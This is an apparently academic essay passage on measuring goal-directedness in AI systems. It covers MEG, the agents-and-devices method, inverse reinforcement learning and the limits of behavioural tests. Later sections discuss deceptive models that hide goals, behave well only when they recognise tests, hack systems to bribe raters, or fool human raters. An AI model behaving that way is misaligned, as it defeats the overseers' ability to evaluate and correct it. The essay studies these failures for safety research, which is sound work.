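Goal-directedness may arise anyway, because developers want systems that can finish long tasks. Ngo and colleagues argue that planning towards goals makes efficient use of limited data and matters most where early choices have much later effects. They therefore expect developers to build networks that can plan, and training to push those networks to represent goals. They cite experiments in which networks without a built-in planner showed signs of planning that carried over to harder problems than those in training. Carlsmith similarly regards generality as one of the best reasons to expect systems that are less sphex-ish, or less bound to rigid routines. People want AI that adapts to new obstacles, and explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal helps it do so.

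Belrose and Pope object that keeping a network's goal fully separate from the rest of the network is inefficient. A network that could serve any goal would have to keep information irrelevant to its present one, and it could not exploit the regularities of its actual tasks. This counts against full separation, but developers could get a system that pursues a task for a month without it, as long as the system copes with most obstacles.

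Month-long tasks reward pursuing one aim for a month and working around obstacles. This should produce aims that stay stable across the situations the tasks cover, and a habit of choosing actions for their results. It also supports a limited form of the second prediction, because a shutdown mid-month would leave the task unfinished. The tasks do not reward concern for anything that happens after they end.

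Ngo and colleagues give reasons why a network might still develop long-term goals. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for it to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French, so a goal can extend beyond the cases in which it was learned. And because many tasks require acquiring resources, training may reinforce acquiring them as a goal in itself. These are good reasons to look for long-term goals, but weaker evidence that such goals will appear, because generalizing from English to French is different from generalizing from a month to a decade.

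Long tasks lend the least support to the prediction that a model will hide its goal. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It has some degree of goal-directedness, because it adapts to many circumstances in ways that reliably help it win. Being a schemer requires substantially more, because AlphaStar would have to play well on the calculation that doing so would bring it power after training. Training on long real-world tasks brings a model closer to meeting that requirement, since those tasks call for more general planning and may teach the model about its own situation. But a model trained this way could still do its work for reasons other than gaining power.

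A system that falls short on all three counts can still do a lot of harm. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy trained with feedback from human raters to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. A system that does the equivalent in accounting or medicine could mislead people for a long time without planning to. Systems without goals of their own will also carry out harmful requests, and they may change people's circumstances faster than people can judge what they want. They differ from goal-directed systems mainly in what happens once somebody notices the harm. The hospital planner that orders endless cleaning and no surgery would hurt patients, but the staff could switch it off, and on Belrose and Pope's account it would not produce a plan to stop them.

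## Formal measures of goal-directedness

The arguments for danger assume different degrees of goal-directedness, and several researchers have tried to measure it. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. To turn this view into a measure, researchers must work out what behaviour a goal predicts and choose a rival explanation to compare it with. The choice of rival matters a great deal, because ascribing a goal to a reflex may predict its behaviour much better than one rival explanation does, but no better than another.

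### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based explanations of a system's behavior with mechanical ones. It begins with three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone, because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically takes a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short, so a system can be an agent in this sense even if it is entirely reactive.

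The calculation starts from a record $\tau$ of what a system observed and did.

1. Take a set of devices. Each device $d$ is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. Give each one a prior weight $w_d$ and average the probabilities they assign to the record: $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d w_d\, p(\tau \mid d)$.
2. Take a set of goals, each of them a utility function $u$. Work out the best actions for $u$ at every point, and suppose that an agent with this goal takes one of them with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise. Nobody knows how error-prone the agent is, so average over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.
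3. Average over the goals as well, with prior weights $w_u$: $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_u w_u\, p(\tau \mid u)$.
4. Give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tested whether a device or an agent better explained the movements of a triangle that they steered through a small walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, while an agent knows the map and wants to reach one of the balloons. The scores are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.0 and the agent explanation 37.5. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation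 scored 11.3 and the device explanation 18.2, which makes an agent about 940 times more probable. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple rule would have had trouble getting there at all. It counted as a device when it turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

In another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1 on this path, worse than the devices' 64.5. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals occasionally, and the agents' score improved to 30.3. Changing the list of agents therefore changed the triangle's classification from probable device to almost certain agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and call their definition relative because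 the probability reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

Langosco and colleagues used the method to check their formal definition of goal misgeneralization in a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. They scripted the paths to resemble what they had seen trained agents do in mazes, so the check tests the definition rather than any particular network. The misgeneralizing policy takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, and its probability of being an agent was 0.9999. A policy that always goes to the real goal had the same probability. To represent a failure of capability, they scripted a policy that moves at random for 50 steps unless it reaches a route it has memorized, which it then follows. Its probability of being an agent was 0.0674.

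The numbers match what the definition requires, but the low one is less informative than it looks. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log probability of $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$. The devices scored 69 on the failing policy and the agents 72, so the device hypothesis won even though it predicted the moves about as well as chance. Similarly, when Orseau and colleagues moved their triangle at random for 100 steps, the probability of an agent was 0.08. The high number is also weaker than it looks, because the devices in this test respond only to the kind of cell in front of them, while the agents can use their location. The test leaves out devices that are tables of rules such as "in this square, go up", and one of these would reproduce the misgeneralizing paths exactly. Including such tables might well leave the verdict unchanged, since a prior spread evenly over all of them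 would give each one very little weight.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better we predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it picks actions at random. The main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

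A perfect cheese-seeker would always move towards the cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues want imperfect ones to count as well. For each level of expected utility that a mouse could attain, they therefore take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. With a single choice, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d,s)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d',s)}},$$

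where $s$ is the position of the cheese, $d$ is the move and $\beta$ stands for how rational the mouse is. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfection. MEG takes whichever $\beta$ predicts the real policy $\pi$ best and compares it with chance. For a series of decisions, with $n_t$ options at step $t$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

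Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and the policy with $\beta = \ln 2$ has the same expected utility. The expected log probability of the mouse's move under that policy is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$, the maximum for one choice between two options.

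MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the MEG score, and that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so ten choices between left and right allow a score of up to 6.9. They interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. Longer tasks offer more opportunity to collect this evidence, so a higher score on a longer task does not indicate a stronger drive.

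They also prove that if a system's choices can affect next week only through their effect on tomorrow, the system must score at least as high on goal-directedness for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Researchers can therefore find some evidence without watching a system for a week. But a high score for tomorrow's state does not show that the system has goals about anything later, and the prediction that it will resist shutdown depends on its having such goals.

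### A mouse that always goes right

I calculated the figures here from MacDermott and colleagues' definition, because they do not discuss a mouse that goes right whatever it sees. If the cheese is on the right in a share $q$ of the trials, the best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese is that it moves towards the cheese with probability $q$. Its score for "cheese" is then $\ln 2 + q \ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$. For "right end", the utility function gives +1 for ending up on the right and −1 for the left.

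| Where the cheese is | Score for "cheese" | Score for "right end" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On the right in 4 trials out of 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Left or right with equal probability | 0 | 0.69 |

The first row corresponds to CoinRun in training, with the cheese standing in for the coin. Both goals get the maximum score, so these scores alone give no reason to prefer either. The scores differ once the cheese moves. In the middle row, the mouse ignores the cheese but still scores 0.19 for "cheese", the same as the mouse that saw the cheese and went towards it four times out of five. A moderate score therefore cannot distinguish weak pursuit of the intended objective from pursuit of a proxy that usually agrees with it.

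The mouse also gets the maximum score for "right end" in every row, although a reflex could explain everything it does in the example. This is because MEG compares a goal only with chance, and a reflex differs from chance as much as any behaviour can.

The agents-and-devices method does include reflexes among the alternatives to agency, but its result depends on how one describes them. Take ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, in which the mouse goes right every time. Suppose an agent wants either the left end or the right end, with equal prior weight. By my calculation, averaging over the error rate gives $p_{\text{agt}} = 1/11$. A device that goes right with some fixed but unknown probability also gives $1/11$, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is one half. If the device may have a different unknown probability for each position of the cheese, $p_{\text{dev}}$ falls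 to $1/6 \times 1/6 = 1/36$, and the probability of an agent rises to 0.77. The mouse's behavior is the same in both cases, but the second device model also allows for responses that depend on the cheese's position, so it assigns less probability to the mouse always going right.

A better way to tell the reflex from the goal is to change how the mouse's actions work. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts when its environment works differently. Suppose a light comes on in half the trials and the controls swap, so that the action for "right" moves the mouse left. A mouse that wants the right end and has learned what the light means will switch actions and still score 0.69. A mouse with only the reflex will end up on the left half the time, and its score for "right end" will drop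 to zero. A mouse that wants the right end but has not learned what the light means would fail in the same way, so the experimenter would first have to rule out a lack of ability.

### Limits of the measure

The best-fitting $\beta$ can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for "cheese", the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a result is accidental, and reliably missing the cheese is also unlikely to be accidental. But direction matters for goal misgeneralization, because an assistant that always booked the flight Alice would like least would score as high for her preferences as a perfect one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this is easy to fix by making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance.

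MEG can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts a system's behavior, but someone still has to choose which variables those functions may depend on. If they may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it would not be very insightful to score a language model with respect to the text it outputs. If the variables leave out what the system is actually pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

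Their experiments show that a search over goals can find a utility function that scores higher than the true reward. In a 4-by-10 grid called CliffWorld, an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They took a policy for the true reward and replaced a tenth of its choices with random ones. Its goal-directedness score was 2.4 for that reward, but 26.1 for the best utility function that a neural network could find. In another test, they enlarged the goal area to four squares. The optimal policy scored 18.9 for the true reward and 35.4 for a utility function that the network found, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better.

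I think these results show a risk in using MEG to detect goal misgeneralization. The second policy was optimal for its intended objective, but its MEG score for another goal was nearly twice as high. A policy can therefore score higher for an unintended goal without failing at the intended one, so evaluators also need to check how well it performs on the intended goal.

Scores also depend on the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. Finding a score also takes a lot of computation, because for each trial value of $\beta$ the algorithm has to work out how an agent would plan through the whole environment, then adjust $\beta$ and start again. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm has to adjust the utility function too, and may settle on one that is not the best.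 With a one-square goal in CliffWorld, the search averaged 34.3, although the true reward scored 37.8. That grid has forty squares, and MacDermott and colleagues say that larger problems may well be intractable. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, so records of behaviour are not enough.

### Training a classifier instead

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for something easier to compute. They ask which of two procedures is more likely to have produced a policy. One procedure might choose every action at random. Another might draw a random reward function and choose a nearly optimal policy for it. A third does the same with a sparse reward function, which rewards only a few states or transitions and so should favour policies that look far ahead. For a policy $\pi_0$, goal-directedness is the ratio

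$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{more goal-directed procedure})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{less goal-directed procedure})}.$$

If both procedures are equally likely beforehand, this equals $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the policy came from the more goal-directed procedure. Xu and Rivera generate many policies with both procedures and train a classifier to estimate $P$. If the classifier estimates $P = 0.9$ for a policy, that policy gets a score of 9.

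Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, where half the policies were optimal and half random. The most useful feature was whether a policy took actions that kept it in the same state, and the next was how many states it could reach. Policies with high scores stayed in place less and reached more states. Xu and Rivera note that Turner's work on power-seeking predicts the same features. This agreement is not very surprising, since Turner's theorems are about optimal policies for random rewards, and the classifier learned from policies of that kind.

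A forum post from the same research fellowship, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, describes a test in Taxi, a simple game about delivering passengers. The experimenters trained the classifier on policies that had each trained for 1,000 episodes, half of them with rewards only in terminal states. It gave high ratings to competent policies and lower ratings to policies the experimenters had scrambled in 70 to 80 places. But the ratings of agents trained on the ordinary game began to fall after about 10,000 episodes. According to the post, classifying a model may therefore take about as much computation as training it. This would be a serious drawback for large models. The falling ratings also suggest that the classifier had partly learned to recognize briefly trained policies.

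Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned one version on mathematics problems with a loss that counted every token (a word or piece of a word) and another with a loss that counted a single random token per sequence. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their internal activations. On models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, the classifier ranked the one-token version as most sparsely trained, a ten-token version next and the all-token version last.

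Rajcic and Søgaard object that this method collects examples of supposedly goal-directed systems in the hope that the classifier will pick up what they have in common. Without exact criteria for goal-directedness, nobody can check whether it has. The objection seems right to me, especially for the language model. If every token is equally likely to be the one used to compute the loss, the one-token loss is on average the same as the loss averaged over all tokens. Both versions then learn to make the same predictions, but one learns from a noisier signal. The classifier may be detecting the effects of that noise, and its success on a second set of problems would not rule this out.

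### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt objective measures in general, partly because of examples against MEG, some of which are unconvincing. In one, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering can't be distinguished from optimal pursuit, and MEG gives every such mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest available score, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, because behaviour in a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

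A second example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the model records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the score is zero. If it also records which side the mouse entered from, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 0.69. This example supports Rajcic and Søgaard's argument, because the mouse's behaviour doesn't determine which description of the outcome to use.

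Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that behavioural measures confuse being directed at a goal with being able to reach it. MEG allows for imperfect agents but still gives them lower scores. For example, a mouse with a cold might always follow its nose but smell the cheese on the wrong side one time in five. If the model includes only the true position of the cheese, the mouse scores 0.19. If it also includes what the mouse smells, the mouse does the best it can with its information and scores 0.69 (again my own calculation). The second model is better, but a researcher has to know about the cold to choose it. Rajcic and Søgaard note that Everitt and colleagues instead estimate a language model's abilities separately, then measure how fully the model uses them.

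Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when two mice compete for the same cheese. The best move for each depends on how the other decides, and a mouse that backs away may be bluffing. Rajcic and Søgaard show that models which capture such reasoning soon become too large to solve. One can still score one mouse's goal-directedness by treating its opponent's habits as a fixed part of the environment, but the score may not hold against an opponent with different habits.

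They offer an experiment as evidence against attempts to read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance, which they take as support for their view that networks do not encode goals directly. But raw weights are an awkward place to look, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes the order of its weights without changing what it computes. I doubt that the experiment counts for much against Xu and Rivera, because they used activations, which depend on what the network does with an input, and were trying to measure how goal-directed a model is, not which task it had learned.

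Rajcic and Søgaard are nevertheless right that these scores describe how well a model fits a system. The mouse with a cold, the black hole and the triangle that changed balloons all got different results under different models. I don't think this makes the measures useless for prediction, because a prediction can depend on a freely chosen model and still turn out to be right or wrong. Two people who watch the mouse that always goes right while the cheese is always on the right may attribute different goals to it, and both can cite a score of 0.69. When the cheese is moved, one of them predicts every move the mouse makes and the other does no better than chance.

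Dependence on the developer's choice of goals and outcomes weakens a finding that a system lacks a goal more than a finding that it has one. A low score for every goal on the developer's list may mean that the system has no goal, or that the developer left its actual goal off the list or described the outcomes too coarsely. A high score for the intended goal is not much more reassuring if it was measured only in training, because a deceptively aligned model would score the same there as an honest one.

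Researchers can make the scores more useful by choosing the variables and candidate goals in advance, fitting them in some situations and testing them in others. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations without first specifying a goal, though they admit that people's uses of AI keep changing and that a simulation may not match later uses. Predicting what an agent will do outside the simulation still requires a hypothesis about which of its tendencies will carry over. A goal that has predicted the agent's choices across many different simulations would be a reasonable candidate.

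## Why behaviour alone may not identify the goal

Even when a system definitely has a goal, an observer may be unable to identify it from behaviour alone. This problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the method in 2000, noted that infinitely many reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment. Observing the agent in more environments removes some of this ambiguity, but not all of it.

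### What experiments can recover

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a harmless kind of ambiguity about an agent's rewards from other kinds. In a world with four states, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same choices in every possible environment as an agent with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second list. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and argue that the two lists describe the same incentives.

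Amin and Singh also consider an agent for which every state has the same reward. Anything such an agent does is optimal, so no number of experiments can rule out that an apparent cheese-seeker is indifferent to everything and has only happened to behave that way. They do not require their method to identify such agents, which amounts to assuming that the agent has a goal.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in any environment the observer has seen. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a walled grid that takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, less than x and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that y has some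 value, and in another the agent goes to y, 4 steps away, rather than to x, 11 steps away. If it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, the rate in their simulations, and stays where it arrives, then by my calculation y is worth at least $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$ times as much as x. Moving the coin in CoinRun was an experiment of this kind.

An experimenter who can build any environment from a known set of states can recover the whole reward function, up to a choice of units, in two stages.

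1. Give the agent a choice between staying in one state for ever and moving to another. Its choice reveals which of them has the higher reward. A single environment can contain many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjust $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

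The number of environments required grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For a thousand states and a tolerance of 0.01, I calculate that fewer than thirty are needed.

This result depends on several assumptions. The agent must act optimally in every environment, including new ones, and its reward function must stay the same across them. The reward must depend on states that the experimenter has listed, and the experimenter must know what the agent would do in every state, including those it never visits. Amin and Singh themselves call unlimited control over the environment unrealistic. They also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best single-maze method still misjudged the value of at least one square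 by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to remove the ambiguity, and notes that most earlier work had relied on a fixed environment.

### A bad planner or a different goal

If the agent may make mistakes, the observer has to infer both what it wants and how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the agent's way of pursuing things as a planner $p$, a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly has to decide which planner and reward produced it. For any planner $p$ there is a reversed planner $-p$, which treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward therefore leaves the policy unchanged:

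$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose a mouse can leave a chamber by three exits, which lead to cheese, an empty box and a trap. A rational mouse values these at 1, 0 and −1 and takes the exit with the highest value, so it goes to the cheese. An anti-rational mouse with the opposite tastes values them at −1, 0 and 1 and takes the exit with the lowest value, so it also goes to the cheese. If an experimenter blocks that exit, both choose the empty box. They will behave identically in any other maze, so the experiments Amin and Singh rely on cannot distinguish them.

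The anti-rational mouse is only a slightly more complicated explanation than the rational one, because its description adds just two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not help, because some of the simplest ones reveal nothing about the agent's goal. One combines a reward that is zero everywhere with a planner that returns the observed policy whatever the reward. Another assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A sensible account of a human is probably longer than either, because it has to describe people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

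Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The assumptions researchers commonly use are less reliable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the field's standard models of how agents choose are wrong in most applications.

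I think the reversed mouse matters less for predicting what an AI system will do than for Armstrong and Mindermann's aim of having machines learn what people value. A machine that served the mouse's supposed hatred of cheese would harm it, but someone who only wants to predict the mouse's next move can use either description. Looking inside the system might not show which description is right either, since a program that minimizes a function does the same thing as one that maximizes the negative of that function.

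Goal misgeneralization raises a less contrived version of this problem. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may want to reach the end of the level and be good at it, or it may want the coin and be bad at looking for it. Either description fits every move under a suitable assumption about how the agent plans. Whether an observer concludes that the agent has a misgeneralized goal or lacks ability therefore depends partly on which mistakes the observer is willing to attribute to it. The two descriptions lead to different predictions if the agent becomes more skilled while its goal stays the same. An agent that wants the coin should start to collect it, whereas one that wants to reach the end should just get there faster.

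### Bounds on behaviour in new environments

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the system acts on a world model, a set of rules about what causes what, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model only has to account for the system's behaviour, so the assumption implies nothing about the system's architecture. The paper also assumes that the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions, their effects and the resulting utility, but not the model.

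Suppose that the environment then changes. For two decisions $d$ and $d^*$, let $\Delta$ be how much more utility the system expects from $d$ than from $d^*$. The observer works out the lowest value that $\Delta$ could take in any world model that fits the data. If that value is above zero, the observer can be sure that the system will not choose $d^*$. In the simplest case, the outcome is either good ($Y=1$) or bad ($Y=0$), and the change fixes one variable $Z$ at a value $z$. The lowest value is then

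$$\min \Delta = P_d(Z=z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=z, Y=0) - 1,$$

where $P_d$ stands for probabilities in the training environment when the system chooses $d$.

One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood-pressure variable $Z$ equals 1 in 40% of the patients it has seen. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Developers are now considering the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes $Z$ at 1. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with $Z$ at 1. Given the data, treatment 1 could therefore succeed in anything from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in anything from 20% to 80%. Treatment 1's advantage could be as low as $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$, and treatment 0's as low as $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Neither number is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

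Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data exactly but imply opposite treatment choices after the change. In one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. Systems using either model have the same goal, patient recovery, but their behaviour in training does not show which treatment they will choose after the change.

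The formula also shows how closely the new environment must resemble the old one before the observer can rule out treatment 0. With the success rates in this example, I calculate that $Z$ would have to equal 1 in more than two thirds of the original patients. Even if treatment 0 never worked in those patients, the share would have to be more than half. Data from several environments can tighten the bounds. If the observer knows only that something about $Z$ will change, the lowest possible $\Delta$ is −1 whatever the data, so the observer can't rule anything out.

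This all assumes the observer knows the system's utility function, but an observer who suspects goal misgeneralization does not. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider a medical system that pursues its own notion of health instead of the real marker. Suppose that whenever the real marker is good, the system's notion agrees with probability at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the lowest possible advantages are −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0. With $\alpha = 0$, both are −1. Predicting such a system requires an assumption about how closely its goal matches the intended one. Good results in training are some evidence of a close match, since a system pursuing an unrelated goal would be unlikely to get them.

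These bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, even contrived ones. But training may strongly favour some models over others, and the bounds tighten if the observer knows something about the real causal structure. So an observer who can't prove which treatment the system will choose may still be able to make a good guess.

### Two models with the same training record

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a post on the website of their employer, DeepMind, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe two possible advanced AI systems. A1, the intended model, does what its designers want, while A2, the deceptive model, hides an undesired goal to avoid being penalised. A reward that favours only the intended behaviour could produce either model, because the two behave identically in training. This is a thought experiment, and the identical behaviour follows from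 their definition of A2.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical A2 system that writes software. Its goal is for people to click the button that accepts its code, and during training the best way to achieve this is to write useful code. Later it hacks into financial systems and uses the money to bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe could not happen.

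Amin and Singh's procedure would not distinguish A1 from A2, even though their goals differ. It assumes that the agent does the best it can within each experiment, as if nothing came after. A2 would treat each experiment as a small part of a longer future, in which pleasing the experimenter now gets A2 more of what it wants later. The experimenter would take A2's answers at face value and recover the intended reward.

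Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a general result. If a model's behaviour can depend on a signal that correlates with being tested, such as the format of a prompt, then passing a finite set of tests shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that behave well under those tests. Some of them may behave quite differently elsewhere. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) also argues that if interactions reveal whether they are tests, behaviour alone cannot rule out a policy that changes after testing. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to behave differently depending on whether a prompt indicated a test. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, it is not evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

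The result does not require deception, because a model may behave well in tests just by overfitting to their format. Santos-Grueiro notes that the tests themselves could not distinguish this fragility from strategic behaviour. I expect fragility to be easier to find in practice, because testers can vary the format until the model fails, whereas a strategic model would look for new signs that it is being tested.

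### When a behavioural test is enough

Bayes' rule makes it possible to work out when testers must look inside a system. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be two hypotheses about its goal. After a test,

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid \text{result})}{P(G_2 \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid G_1)}{P(\text{result} \mid G_2)} \times \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}.$$

If both hypotheses predict the same result in every test that anyone can run, the first fraction on the right is always 1. No number of tests will then change the odds, so any evidence that favours one hypothesis has to come from somewhere else.

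A behavioural test can better distinguish two goals if somebody has thought of both and can stage a situation in which they call for different actions. The system must also be competent enough to pursue either goal in that situation, and it must not change its behaviour because it recognises a test. CoinRun largely meets these conditions, since moving the coin is easy and nothing in the agent's play suggests that it distinguishes tests from training. So does another hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, in which a system learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The system may learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever she prefers. Its developers can test for this before a pandemic by simulating a conversation in which Alice asks for a video call.

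Someone has to think of testing the scheduler with a video call. Shah and colleagues list other conditions that are the same throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in developed countries. A goal may depend on any of them, and developers are unlikely to vary them all.

Testing at random is a poor substitute for knowing what to look for. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that misbehave only on certain inputs, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. To meet at least one of them with probability $1-\eta$, a tester needs about

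$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

random tests. If one input in 10,000 triggers the bad behaviour, a 95% chance of meeting one takes about 30,000 tests. Choosing each test in the light of earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the triggers follow no pattern that the tester can exploit. But one of Srivastava's own examples is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing, and a tester who suspects that snow matters can simply drive the car in snow.

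Even well-chosen behavioural tests fail to identify a system's goal if the system can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in them. They also fail if nobody can stage the situation that would reveal the goal. A real opportunity to take control of a bank's computers is too dangerous to offer as a test, and a fake one may not be convincing. In other cases, the situation depends on an ability the system does not have yet. Developers who want to know the goal before deployment then have to examine the system's internals or rely on what they know about how training shapes goals.

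A deceptive model that recognises most tests may still be caught. Suppose it mistakes one staged opportunity in a hundred for a real one and acts on it. By Srivastava's formula, about 300 such tests would give a 95% chance of catching it. The model could avoid this by behaving well whenever it is unsure, but then it would also behave well in much of its real use. Testers therefore benefit from making tests more realistic and from making real use look more like a test. How well current models recognise tests has to be measured.

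Whether inspection is necessary depends partly on how goal-directed the system is supposed to be. A good behavioural test should reveal a simple proxy that the system has no reason to hide, but A2 could pass the test because it has a long-term goal and understands its situation. Claims that assume more goal-directedness are therefore generally harder to check from behaviour.

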